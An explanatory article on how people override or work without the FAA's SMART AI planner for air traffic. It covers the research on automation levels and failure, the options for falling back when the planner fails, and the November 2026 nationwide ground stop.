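# Human fallback and override for AI systems that advise on long-range operational plans

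## How planning ahead differs from controlling the operation

Human fallback and override are arrangements that let people reject an AI system's advice or carry on without the system. They matter most in operations where a mistake can kill people or black out a city, such as air traffic control, the power grid, shipping and nuclear plants. In some of these fields, software called a *planner* now forecasts conditions and recommends schedules and routes hours, days or weeks ahead, while people keep control from minute to minute. In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the country's air traffic control, began using a planner called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories).

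In *strategic planning*, people make decisions about schedules, routes and capacity hours to months before the operation. CAPA's *We've got a real opportunity to do something transformational with AI* (2026) includes an example that FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave in May 2026, in which the agency could take the airlines' September schedule, find flights that would conflict, and adjust their paths in advance. In *tactical control*, the people on duty have seconds or minutes to keep the operation safe as it happens. CNN's *Why AI can’t replace air traffic controllers* describes a small aircraft whose cockpit indicators cannot confirm that its landing gear is down. The controller has the pilot fly low past the tower, looks at the wheels, and calls out the fire trucks as a precaution before the aircraft circles back to land.

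A planner works from forecasts, has time to compare alternatives and can propose changes to hundreds of flights at once, while a controller works from the current display and radio calls and can deal only with the aircraft already there. Planning errors can also take longer to detect. If a controller turns an aircraft the wrong way, the display shows it within a minute or so, but a bad plan made on Monday for Thursday can be indistinguishable from a good one until Thursday.

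In an *override*, a person rejects, changes, suspends or withdraws a recommendation while the planner keeps running. For example, a control center manager overrides the planner by turning down a reroute that would send aircraft through airspace where two controllers have called in sick. *Fallback* is how the operation runs when the planner is unavailable or people no longer trust it. An air traffic service that lost its planner at noon might go back to telephone conferences and spreadsheets, and accept fewer arrivals per hour until the evening. In November 2026, members of Congress asked the FAA what safeguards would keep air traffic control going during a SMART outage, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*.

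Researchers who study how people work with automation use the term *automation surprise* for cases where automation does something its users did not expect or cannot explain. In July 2013, the crew of Asiana Airlines flight 214 expected the autothrottle of their Boeing 777 to hold their speed as they approached San Francisco. The autothrottle was in a mode that did not hold speed. The aircraft slowed and hit the seawall short of the runway, and three passengers died.

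*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking the evidence. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that Bedford told Congress about a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture reflected, forcing 19 flights bound for Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport to divert. If an AI planner had proposed a route based on that outdated picture, a manager who approved it without checking the live radar would be showing automation bias.

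*Deskilling* is the loss of an ability through lack of practice after automation takes over the task. A traffic manager who could once work out by hand how many arrivals an airport could take in low cloud might be unable to do so after three years of reading the number off a screen. This weakens fallback, which depends on people being able to do the task without the system. Automation bias makes an override of little use in practice, because a manager who never checks the system's advice has no grounds for objecting to it.

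### The three layers of conflict management

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for civil aviation, distinguishes planning from control in its *Global Air Traffic Management Operational Concept* (2005). ICAO defines a conflict as a situation in which an aircraft may come closer to another aircraft or other hazard than the rules permit. For two airliners at cruising height under US radar control, the usual minimum is five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. ICAO divides conflict management into three layers, all of which may be needed on a single stormy afternoon.

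The first layer, *strategic conflict management*, consists of laying out the airspace, balancing demand against capacity, and merging traffic into orderly flows. If thunderstorms are expected to cross an arrival route at five o'clock, traffic managers hold some flights at their departure gates and send others around the weather. ICAO uses "strategic" for whatever comes before the tactical stage, so this layer includes everything from next season's schedule to a change of route after take-off.

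*Separation provision* is the second layer. A controller sees two of the rerouted aircraft closing on each other and tells one to turn 20 degrees right. If that fails, the last layer is *collision avoidance*, in which equipment in the two cockpits detects the danger and directs one crew to climb and the other to descend.

Under ICAO's rules, separation provision by controllers must meet its safety target without counting the collision avoidance equipment in the cockpit. Controllers do, however, rely on strategic conflict management, which is meant to reduce the need for separation to a level they can manage. When it fails, they still have every means of separating aircraft that they had before, but they may have more aircraft to separate than intended.

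### The same division in a power grid and an airline

Grid operators plan a day ahead because a large steam-driven power plant can need many hours to warm up. The operator forecasts demand for each hour of the next day and decides which generators should be running, a step engineers call commitment. During the day itself, the operator tells each running generator how much to produce, which is called real-time dispatch. In the organized US electricity markets, the operator sends new instructions about every five minutes, and automatic controls correct the balance between supply and demand every few seconds in between.

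If the day-ahead plan commits too little generating capacity, control room staff cannot bring a cold steam plant online at short notice. They can start fast gas turbines, buy power from neighboring grids or, when those options run out, cut off some customers. These are all tactical decisions, and the plan has already determined which of them are still available.

An airline sets its crew schedule weeks in advance. Planners match pilots and cabin crew to flights within the legal limits on working hours, and decide how many people to keep in reserve at each base. On the day, the operations desk takes over. If fog delays a crew past their legal hours, the desk can call in a reserve crew if the schedule provided one, borrow a crew from a later flight, or cancel the flight. Dispatchers at Alaska Airlines and other carriers also use an AI tool, Flyways AI, to plan individual flights. KUNR's *Do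 AI and air traffic control mix?* describes it as similar to SMART. Air Space Intelligence of Boston built both.

### What SMART does

Bedford complains that airlines now "schedule however they want" and leave the FAA, and ultimately the controller, to sort out the result. The agency also has trouble foreseeing that result. None of its facilities has a unified view of the entire national airspace, he said in OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026). Data on weather, traffic and airport capacity sit in different systems, and staff often consult numerous screens and spreadsheets to combine them, according to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), which announced the SMART contract. The contract also covers Flow Management Data and Services, a new data system for the FAA's national Command Center. SMART is an enhancement within that system.

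SMART draws on about 200 data streams. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* lists weather patterns, flight paths, traffic flow and controller staffing among them. Phillip Buckendorf, the chief executive of Air Space Intelligence, added turbulence, winds and runway closures in an interview with KUNR. The number of aircraft a center can handle depends on how many controllers are working, so an out-of-date roster could lead SMART to overstate capacity even if its weather forecast is accurate.

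SMART uses these inputs to predict where traffic will exceed capacity and to recommend routes and departure times. It also works out the best order of arrivals, according to an Ars Technica report that Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026) reproduces. Bedford said in May that three vendors had each built a digital twin, a simulation of the real airspace, and that all of them matched it "at about a 96% confidence level". That figure means little unless we know what it measures. A simulation can match the airspace on ordinary days and still do badly on stormy ones, when people most need the forecast.

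Officials have differed on how far ahead SMART can plan. At the launch, the FAA spoke of planning "hours, days and even weeks ahead". In June it had promised to deal with delays "days, weeks, and even months in advance", and Flying's *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* reported a hope of predicting conditions up to six months out. The first uses are at the near end of that range. Bedford said at the launch that the agency was making "subtle trajectory changes" and sending the Command Center advisories about weather.

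The FAA has been firmer about what SMART does not do. The system cannot replace controllers or take control of an aircraft, according to agency statements summarized in ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool*. It is intended for traffic managers, who look after the airspace as a whole. AVweb's earlier report, *FAA Turns to AI To Ease ATC Strain*, presented the tool as a way for controllers to identify potential conflicts sooner, which sounds like keeping aircraft safely apart. Part of the confusion comes from the word "conflict". When Bedford speaks of "thousands of scheduling conflicts", he means flights competing for the same capacity, which usually causes a delay.

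FedScoop says the tool is meant to cut delays and cancellations, not to improve safety. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, blurs that distinction a little. In it, the agency writes that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart and that "SMART helps them do that."

### One recommendation, from Washington to the control room

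Suppose that at 10 a.m. SMART forecasts storms at 5 p.m. across the usual route into Reagan National and recommends that six flights from the south take a longer path to the west. FAA specialists in Washington are the first to see this. They analyze the system's data and forward recommendations to the Air Traffic Control System Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, according to *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026). If the specialists know of a reason the western path will not work, they can decide not to forward the recommendation.

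The Command Center in Warrenton is responsible for balancing demand against capacity nationwide, in a system where the FAA coordinates up to 50,000 flights a day, with 5,000 aircraft in the air at the busiest times. Its staff discuss weather, runway construction and other constraints with the airlines and control facilities. The Command Center sends the recommendation to the facilities that would handle the six flights, including one or more of the 22 en route centers, which control traffic between airports. Local management at those facilities decides whether to carry it out.

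Accounts differ on who makes this final decision. Ars Technica reports that local air traffic controllers do, while Ryan, ExecutiveGov and FedScoop report that the facility's managers or leaders do. The second account is more likely, because a controller busy separating aircraft at ten o'clock has neither the time nor the overview to judge a plan for five o'clock.

So the controller acts only after the last approval. Each controller at an en route center manages all the traffic in one sector, a block of airspace that can span more than 30,000 cubic miles. At five o'clock the six flights enter the western sector, where the controller has to handle them like any other traffic. The controller can turn them, slow them down or change their altitude, but can't hold them at their gates, which was possible only in the morning.

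SMART's advice also goes through the airlines. In CAPA's *FAA Administrator* (2026), Bedford said in October that the FAA will use the system to "provide recommendations to the airlines on their own schedules". MeriTalk reports that the agency is already testing it with airlines to find better routes for the flight plans they submit. An airline that takes this advice files a different plan, and the controller sees the change as the airline's own choice.

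### How a plan reaches the controller without giving an order

Human controllers will still keep aircraft apart, which is why Dave Riley, a retired controller, played down the fear of a rogue AI in WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). But safety also depends on how many aircraft are in a sector at a given time, and the plan largely determines that number in advance.

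Suppose the controller of that sector can safely handle 15 aircraft at once and an ordinary afternoon brings 11. The six rerouted flights raise the total to 17. Each reroute is sensible on its own, but together they overload the controller, even if no two aircraft are on converging paths. The controller can ask for a second or third person to assist, or supervisors can split the sector in two and give half to another team. Both options require more staff, and the FAA is still thousands of certified controllers short, according to WWNO. Without the extra staff, the controller has to refuse aircraft from the neighboring sector, where a colleague must then hold them.

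The FAA's case for SMART depends on this link between plan and workload. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised that the system would "reduce stress on air traffic controllers", and it can do so only by changing the traffic that reaches their sectors. A bad plan can add to their workload in the same way, even when every radar and radio is working.

The effect must be slight for now, since by the FAA's count SMART helped to reroute 180 flights in its first 50 days, fewer than four a day. But Buckendorf's stated aim is the best path "for every flight across the country", and at that scale it will no longer be enough for managers to approve recommendations one at a time. A manager in Atlanta can judge whether Atlanta has room for six more flights, but the Command Center has to judge whether a hundred accepted recommendations will together overfill a sector in Ohio at five o'clock. Its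 staff may have little evidence for that besides the planner's own forecast.

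## Deciding what the planner may influence

An organization that adopts a planner has to decide how much of the planning to hand over. It could use the software only to gather weather reports and flight positions, or let it change flight plans without human approval. Most systems fall in between, and researchers still disagree about how much an operation can hand over before its people struggle to cope with a failure.

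### Four stages of work and the European levels

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided a task into four stages, any of which a machine can take over. The first is acquiring information, such as radar images of a storm. The second is analyzing it, for example to work out that the storm will block an arrival route at five o'clock. The third is choosing an action, such as sending six flights around to the west, and the fourth is carrying it out by giving the crews their new routes.

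Automation can do more or less of the work within each stage. In choosing an action, a less automated aid lists several routes and lets the traffic manager pick one. A more automated aid picks the route and puts it into effect unless the manager objects in time. An operation can also automate one stage heavily and the next not at all. For example, people can make a decision themselves using a fully automatic forecast.

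SMART covers the first two stages, acquiring and analyzing information. It also covers part of the third by recommending routes and departure times, but FAA staff and local managers still make the choice, and SMART doesn't carry anything out.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems by level. In the second issue of its concept paper on AI, EASA describes Level 1 systems as those that enhance human capabilities. Level 2 is "human-AI teaming", which includes systems that make decisions automatically under human oversight. In a proposed third issue, EASA also explores Level 3, "advanced automation", where the user may be at a remote location or not present at all.

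On this scale SMART is at Level 1, because its recommendations don't affect a flight until a person accepts them. It would move to Level 2 if it sent out routes itself while the staff in Warrenton watched and stepped in when they disagreed. The level depends on who has the authority to decide, so SMART would formally stay at Level 1 even if managers approved every recommendation within seconds.

EASA is working to bring these levels into European regulation. In Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, it responded to the EU's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, and the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular fields of aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists air traffic management among the fields that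 EASA's guidelines cover. None of this binds the FAA, but a European air traffic service that wanted a planner like SMART would probably have to assign it a level.

A single level of automation for a whole system can be hard to use. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), cite an FAA working group that looked at how airlines manage cockpit automation. Several airlines had begun with a strict hierarchy of levels but dropped it because pilots switch the autopilot, autothrottle and other features on and off in combinations that don't fit the hierarchy.

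The same problem arises with a planner that produces several kinds of output. An air traffic service might accept SMART's order of arrivals almost automatically, but treat its prediction of a sector's traffic as only one input among several. The service can also limit the planner to certain airspace. Before the launch, Flying reported that the first demonstration of SMART would focus on en route airspace at 24,000 feet and above, where aircraft are mostly cruising and controllers have more room to turn them than near a runway.

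### Does more automation make failures worse?

An old worry about automation is that handing more of a task to a machine improves results while the machine works but makes them worse when it fails. Wickens called this the *lumberjack effect*, after the saying that the taller a tree is, the harder it falls.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested this idea by pooling 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. In a typical experiment, volunteers looked for faults in a simulated process or kept its readings within limits. In some experiments, the researchers then removed the automation without warning, and the volunteers had to do the task by hand.

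Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the team worked with rankings. A study scored +1 if every increase in automation significantly improved performance, −1 if every increase significantly worsened it, and 0 if it showed no significant differences. Mixed results fell in between. The average score was +0.51 across 16 studies while the automation worked, and −0.34 across nine studies when it broke down and people took over.

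The harm was greatest when automation went from analyzing information to choosing an action. In the six studies that made that comparison, the average score was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. The team suggested that people become familiar with the situation by choosing an action themselves, and that this familiarity helps them when the machine stops.

A traffic manager who sees only that a sector will be full at five o'clock has to look for room elsewhere, and so learns which neighboring sectors are nearly full too. If SMART gives her a finished reroute, she can approve it without learning this. Offering a finished solution was the step that did the most harm in these experiments, and SMART already does it.

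The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, however. Only two of the six studies measured how people performed after a complete breakdown, and Onnasch and her co-author Dietrich Manzey had worked on both. The score also measures how consistently performance got worse, not by how much. People who took a few seconds longer to find each fault could produce the same −0.90 as people who missed most of the faults. An air traffic service therefore can't use it to work out how many fewer flights its staff could handle if the planner failed.

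In the pooled results, Onnasch and her colleagues also found no safe medium level of automation, since each increase seemed to add some risk. This cast doubt on the popular compromise of medium automation, which Endsley and Kiris had found in 1995 to be best at keeping people ready to take over. Onnasch and her colleagues advised that people keep at least some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a return to manual work would be a serious matter.

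Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who run experiments in realistic control room simulators, doubted that these findings would apply to professionals. They pointed out in a 2018 paper that only four of the 18 studies had tested anyone other than students. Those four had inconsistent results for routine work. Airline pilots did better with more automation in a 2001 study, military personnel did worse in a 2009 study, and the other two studies found no difference.

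That is a fair criticism of the claim that automation reliably helps, but the four studies offer very little evidence about breakdowns. Only one, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), has a score for performance after a breakdown. Its participants were en route air traffic controllers, and the score was 0.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then reported an experiment of their own. Licensed operating crews in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator followed test procedures on a computerized system, carrying them out by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. More automation didn't make the crews worse at handling a failure or change their workload. Their situation awareness (their grasp of what was going on in the plant) improved, although the lumberjack effect predicts a decline.

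Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in the same year with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation). Their most serious objection is that the failure in the experiment was in the simulated plant, where a relief valve didn't close, while the procedure system kept working. A working aid ought to help a crew deal with a broken valve, so the result doesn't show how the same crew would have managed if the aid had stopped or given wrong instructions.

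The reply also questions the finding on situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning had asked the crews which plant readings were important. A well-trained operator can answer that without knowing whether a particular valve is open or shut. In their own ratings, the crews reported more trouble staying involved in the task as automation increased, which suggests the opposite of the finding. With only eight crews, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a real difference.

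Wickens and colleagues add that the experiment had no measure of routine performance, and they quote the 2020 paper's acknowledgment of this. In 2018, Jamieson and Skraaning had listed a routine score of 0 for what appears to be the same experiment. Without a routine measure, the experiment can't show whether automation helped the crews in normal conditions, which is half of the trade-off. Wickens and colleagues also admit that their own meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex workplaces, and they call the question open.

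In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that a definition of failure can be too narrow as well as too broad, and they use three aviation safety events to challenge narrow definitions. Their point applies well to planners, because SMART can give traffic managers a bad plan when its roster is out of date, even though nothing has broken down.

The laboratory studies show that novices can do worse when automation that helped them choose suddenly stops. The nuclear experiment found no sign that a highly automated aid makes professionals worse at handling a fault elsewhere, as long as the aid keeps working. Neither is much evidence about what happens when a plan made at 10 a.m. goes wrong at 5 p.m. Traffic managers would usually have more time to recover than a volunteer in a laboratory, but they would also have to manage a pattern of traffic they hadn't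 arranged.

Until someone tests traffic managers in that situation, it is sensible to treat the step from forecasting to recommending as an increase in risk. A planner should recommend a route only where the staff can still work one out without it.

### Does separate software make SMART safe?

The FAA responds to worries about failure by saying that SMART is separate from the systems controllers use in towers and en route centers. Bedford told a House subcommittee this on December 1, 2026, according to MeriTalk. The FAA had made a similar argument about the nationwide ground stop of November 13, which came three days after it expanded SMART across the country. AVweb reports that the agency ruled out SMART as a contributor to the telecommunications failure behind the stop, noting that SMART doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

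If the systems are as separate as the FAA says, the arrangement is worth having because a crash in SMART would leave the radar displays working. An attacker who corrupted SMART's recommendations couldn't use them to change where an aircraft appears on a controller's screen, and no recommendation could become an instruction to a pilot without a person in between.

However, many complaints about SMART concern people's work, which separate software does little to protect. Members of Congress wrote in an October letter that frontline staff had learned of the launch only days in advance or not at all, and had no time to learn how SMART fitted into their work (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). Representative Don Beyer of Virginia said he had learned that controllers had no part in designing SMART and no training on it before the launch, according to Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents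 as Guinea Pigs'*. Other House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the program. FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* reports that one of their concerns was that SMART might interfere with controllers' decisions.

At the December hearing, Representative Rick Larsen said that if SMART had no tactical role, the main aviation labor groups should be confirming it. "We are hearing the opposite," he said. Another member, Hank Johnson, asked which benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand. Bedford replied that the FAA had assigned a safety officer to the project and that SMART was separate from controllers' systems, but MeriTalk reports that he named no specific benchmarks. Separation limits how a fault spreads but doesn't affect how often the advice is right, so it can't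 substitute for those benchmarks.

Controllers can depend on a planner even if their computer system is not connected to it, most directly through the traffic it helps direct. If SMART stops at three o'clock, flights that managers have already sent west on its advice will keep going west, and the controller there will have to handle them.

Staffing can create a second link. If supervisors begin to arrange breaks, training and overtime around SMART's forecasts, the number of people on duty will also depend on the planner. An overly optimistic forecast could then both send extra aircraft into a sector and lead the supervisor to think the sector needs fewer people.

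Better forecasts can also lead managers to use up spare capacity. Suppose a sector can handle 15 aircraft at once, and forecasts made without SMART can be wrong by up to three. Careful managers would plan for no more than 12. If SMART reduces the largest error to one, they can plan for 14, and more flights will leave on time. If SMART then fails, the staff go back to forecasts that can be wrong by three, but they have already planned for 14 aircraft, so as many as 17 may arrive.

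These numbers are invented. The problem they illustrate gets worse as the planner improves, because managers keep less in reserve when they trust the forecast more. The FAA could avoid it by telling managers to keep planning for 12, but it would lose some of the reduction in delays that it bought SMART to achieve.

Shared data makes a recommendation harder to check. Bedford told the subcommittee that SMART's predictive weather data could have helped planners find a way around the storm behind the Reagan National diversions. That depends on SMART having fresher or better data than the FAA's own weather systems. If both relied on the same late feed, SMART's route could look clear on a manager's usual weather screen, and she might take this as confirmation. The two systems may also share a communications network, in which case one failure could cut off both.

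### What a storm reroute commits people to

An air traffic service can look for these dependencies by listing what each plan changes, who relies on the change, and when it becomes too late to reverse it. The table lists these for the six flights to Reagan National that SMART recommended sending west around the five o'clock storms. In this example, some controllers finish work at 2 p.m., and at about 4:15 p.m. the flights reach the point where the western path splits from the usual one. These times are illustrative and don't come from an FAA procedure.

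| What the plan provides | Tactical decision that relies on it | Last moment to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Later departure times for two of the flights | How the western controller fits the six flights in among the other traffic | When the aircraft leaves its gate. After takeoff, controllers can only slow it, lengthen its path or have it circle |
| The longer western path | Whether the western controller can accept more aircraft from the neighboring sector | About 4:15 p.m., where the two paths split |
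| An estimate of the extra distance and delay, which the airline uses to decide how much fuel to load | How long controllers can keep the aircraft circling before it has to divert | When the aircraft leaves its gate |
| A forecast of heavy traffic in the western sector | Whether the supervisor can split the sector between two teams | 2 p.m., unless the supervisor has asked enough controllers to stay |
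| A forecast of light traffic in the usual sector | Whether the supervisor there can open a second position if traffic builds up | 2 p.m., when the spare controllers go home |
| The order of arrivals at Reagan National | Which aircraft the approach controller brings in first | A few minutes before the aircraft line up for the runway |

Suppose that at 3:30 p.m. the storms drift west onto the new path and will clearly miss the usual one. A manager can still withdraw the reroute, because the flights won't reach the split for another 45 minutes. But the supervisor of the usual sector let the spare controllers go at 2 p.m., expecting six fewer flights. If the manager sends those flights back, they may overload the controllers who remain. The manager still has the authority to override the plan, but no longer has the staff to do so safely, because the supervisor relied on the plan when sending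 controllers home.

Fuel raises a different problem because nobody can add more once the aircraft is in the air. If the flights return to the shorter path, the fuel they loaded for the longer one gives them extra time to circle. But if SMART underestimates the delay and an airline loads fuel to match, the aircraft may not have enough. Airlines carry reserves for this reason, but a long enough delay will still force the crew to divert.

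An operation can use the table to help decide how much influence to give each kind of output. The approach controller can change the order of arrivals almost until the aircraft line up for the runway, so letting SMART's suggestion stand unless someone objects does little harm. The forecast of light traffic needs more care, because a supervisor may act on it hours before anyone can tell whether it was right. Someone could check it against a forecast made without SMART before letting people go. The supervisor could also keep the spare controllers until 4:15 p.m., so that the usual sector has enough staff for as long as the manager can still send the flights back to it.

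## Choosing what the operation falls back to

If SMART stops at noon on a stormy day, traffic managers need to already know what they will do without it. Working that out then would use up the hours in which they could still hold flights at their gates. An operation can prepare by choosing its *fallback states*, which are predefined conditions in which it is safe without the planner, such as a reduced number of arrivals per hour.

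### Five fallback states, from mildest to most severe

The least disruptive fallback is to keep using the last valid plan until it reaches a set age. Staff need a copy stored outside the planner, marked with the time of the forecasts behind it. Flights carry on as arranged at first, but the plan becomes unsafe once the weather or staffing no longer matches it. The age limit should therefore depend on what the plan covers. A seasonal schedule might last for weeks, while an order of arrivals may be useless after 20 minutes. Staff should also count the age from the oldest data, since a plan issued at noon from a 6 a.m. roster relies on staffing data that is already six hours old.

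Keeping the last plan makes sense only if the planner has stopped running. If managers no longer trust the planner, they have to suspect its last plan too, because the fault may have begun hours before anyone noticed.

A second option is to return to the older planning system. For the FAA this is the Traffic Flow Management System (TFMS), which the Command Center uses to balance demand against capacity. Staff need live data and recent practice with the older tools. If the older forecasts are less accurate, managers also have to return to the lower traffic levels they planned for before SMART. This fallback is dangerous if they keep planning for the higher levels, or if both systems receive the same bad data.

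Managers can do without forecasting software by using routes and rates that the facilities and airlines agreed on months earlier. The agreement sets which routes flights will take around a blocked area and how many aircraft per hour each facility will accept. On the day, staff need only the list of routes and rates and a telephone. Flights take longer, and because the rates have to be low enough for bad conditions, airlines lose capacity when conditions are good. The arrangement fails if a storm blocks the agreed route, or if fewer controllers are working than the agreed rate requires.

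Working by hand can be slow even when it is safe. In September 2025, an automation fault forced controllers at Denver to transfer flights between facilities manually, and delays averaged 30 to 45 minutes, according to The Standard's *More than 1800 flights disrupted at Dallas airports due to telecom*.

The next step is to cut demand by reducing the number of scheduled flights. The FAA did this in November 2025, during a government shutdown in which controllers worked without pay. It ordered airlines to cut domestic flights at 40 airports by 4 percent, rising in steps to 10 percent within about a week (AAAE, *FAA Issues Emergency Order Restricting Air Carrier Operations at 40 Airports*, 2025). An agency needs legal power over the airlines to do this, and the airlines need time to rearrange aircraft and crews.

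The FAA issued that order in the evening, and the first cut took effect the next day. That is fast for an airline schedule but far too slow when a planner fails at noon and storms are due at five. An even cut can also leave the worst congestion in place, since removing 10 percent of Atlanta's flights may do little for an overloaded sector in Ohio.

The most severe choice is to stop new work. In air traffic this is a ground stop, which holds aircraft at their departure airports. It needs one authority that can reach every airport, and it strands passengers, crews and aircraft in the wrong cities. It can become unsafe if arrivals fill an airport's parking space while nothing leaves, or if aircraft already flying have to circle until they run short of fuel. A power grid has no real equivalent because customers keep drawing electricity, so the closest its operator can come is to cut some of them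 off.

An air traffic service that loses its planner should rarely need a ground stop, because controllers still have their radar and radios. Pre-agreed routes and rates will usually be enough if managers adopt them before the affected flights leave. The more severe states are for days when something else fails too, or when managers notice the failure too late.

### After the FAA retires its older system

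The FAA intends to replace TFMS with Flow Management Data and Services, the new data system that includes SMART. The FAA's *Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS)*, last updated in September 2025, allows five years for the change and describes the new system's scope as equivalent to that of TFMS. It sets no date for switching TFMS off and does not mention SMART.

While both systems exist, managers who lose SMART can go back to TFMS. Once TFMS is gone, their fallback will be the new system with SMART turned off. This may work well if only SMART has failed. But if the new system goes down, or sends bad data to everything that runs on it, SMART and the fallback will fail together.

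The FAA could keep TFMS running as a spare, but it would have to pay for the aging software and data feeds and give managers regular practice on it. It would be cheaper to make sure the new system can show traffic counts and weather while SMART is off, and to keep the agreed routes and rates somewhere that depends on neither the new system nor SMART. The FAA should not switch off TFMS until managers have handled a busy, stormy day on the new system with SMART off. If they can't, retiring TFMS would remove a fallback state, and a SMART failure would leave them with only the pre-agreed routes and rates.

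### The ground stop of November 13, 2026

The FAA used the most severe fallback state three days after it expanded SMART nationwide. The trouble began with L3Harris, the contractor that operates the agency's telecommunications network and was helping to replace its copper lines with fiber. An L3Harris technician failed to install new equipment at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, on October 21 and returned on Friday, November 13.

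According to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*, Bedford told a House subcommittee that the main fiber line had a fault the technician didn't know about. The fault prevented him from configuring the new router properly, but he forced the change through. This set off "a cascading event on a backup copper line" and flooded the network with signals.

The network was soon receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to AVweb's *Data Surge Linked to Nationwide FAA Outage*. Older switches and routers couldn't keep up. Radar data and radio links became unreliable at 17 of the 22 en route centers, and the trouble spread to several facilities that guide aircraft into and out of airports. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had at first said all the en route centers were affected.

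The FAA halted traffic in Chicago and then announced a nationwide stop at 3:54 p.m. Eastern Time, as The Korea Times' *US grounds flights nationwide after air traffic control communications outage* (2026) reports. The Command Center told all airports to hold departures until further notice and said it would handle inbound international flights case by case, according to CBS News' *FAA ground stop halts flights at DFW and Dallas Love Field airports*. It made exceptions for medical flights, critical cargo and law enforcement.

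About 3,500 aircraft were already in the air. Controllers never completely lost radar or radio, Duffy said, and they used what they had to bring those aircraft down safely. L3Harris blocked network traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where similar work had finished about three weeks earlier. The network stabilized, and the FAA let departures resume at 8:15 p.m.

#### Times and counts

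Published accounts put the closure at between four and about five hours. Duffy said the trouble began at 3:36 p.m., according to The Korea Times' *US to resume flights after air traffic network failure sparks chaos* (2026). The stop ended 4 hours 39 minutes after that and 4 hours 21 minutes after it was announced. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* puts the order at "approximately 3:30 p.m.", which is probably rounded, since it is earlier than the first trouble.

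Sources also differ on how many aircraft were in the air. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said more than 3,000, and Duffy said more than 3,500. CBS News counted about 3,000 at 3:30 p.m., but included only aircraft bound for US airports.

Counts of canceled flights differ much more, mostly because they rose through the evening. FlightAware, a flight-tracking service, had counted 5,000 at 8 p.m., according to Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026). Flightradar24, another tracker, had counted nearly 10,000 by 11:30 p.m. Military & Aerospace Electronics cites 9,132 cancellations from FlightAware, but also gives a total of about 12,462 without explaining it. The best estimate for Friday is between 9,000 and 10,000, and the ground stop did not cause all of them. The Korea Times' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to dig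 out* (2026) reports that airlines canceled more than 2,500 flights on Saturday.

For all three days, The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* gives more than 18,000 "flight disruptions", which could include delays. Two days later, the newspaper's *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* described the same number as cancellations. The first description is more likely to be correct, because the daily cancellation counts total only about 14,000, even with the 1,500 that Flightradar24 had already recorded for Sunday.

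#### Who was at fault

On November 30, L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of routers and said that recently converting a circuit from copper to fiber had made it worse. Two days later, Duffy told a Senate subcommittee that the router was sound but L3Harris had configured and placed it so that messages circulated repeatedly. "This was our vendor's error," he said, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. He also admitted that the FAA should have supervised its contractor better.

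The chief executive of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the device's maker, said the device wasn't a router and had worked as L3Harris configured it. He added that L3Harris had no need for a multicasting feature, which sends the same message to many recipients, according to AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage*.

In all three accounts, messages multiplied until they swamped the network, but the accounts differ on who should have prevented it. None fully explains why L3Harris had installed 68 of these devices without incident, which Senator Maria Cantwell asked about in AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*. The faulty fiber line in Bedford's account would at least distinguish El Dorado from the other sites. An incompatibility between two kinds of router would do so only if the other sites lacked one of them.

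The dispute may take some time to settle. Duffy said that L3Harris had withheld its network logs, but the company said FAA officials had begun reading them at its headquarters on November 14. Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris's management of the network and audit the FAA's oversight.

Air Space Intelligence joined the FAA in ruling out SMART as a cause. Duffy said SMART has no connection to STARS or ERAM, which controllers use to track aircraft (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). The agency and the vendor both have an interest in clearing SMART, but L3Harris also blamed routers, even though it would have gained from finding another cause.

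### Stopping departures leaves the aircraft already in the air

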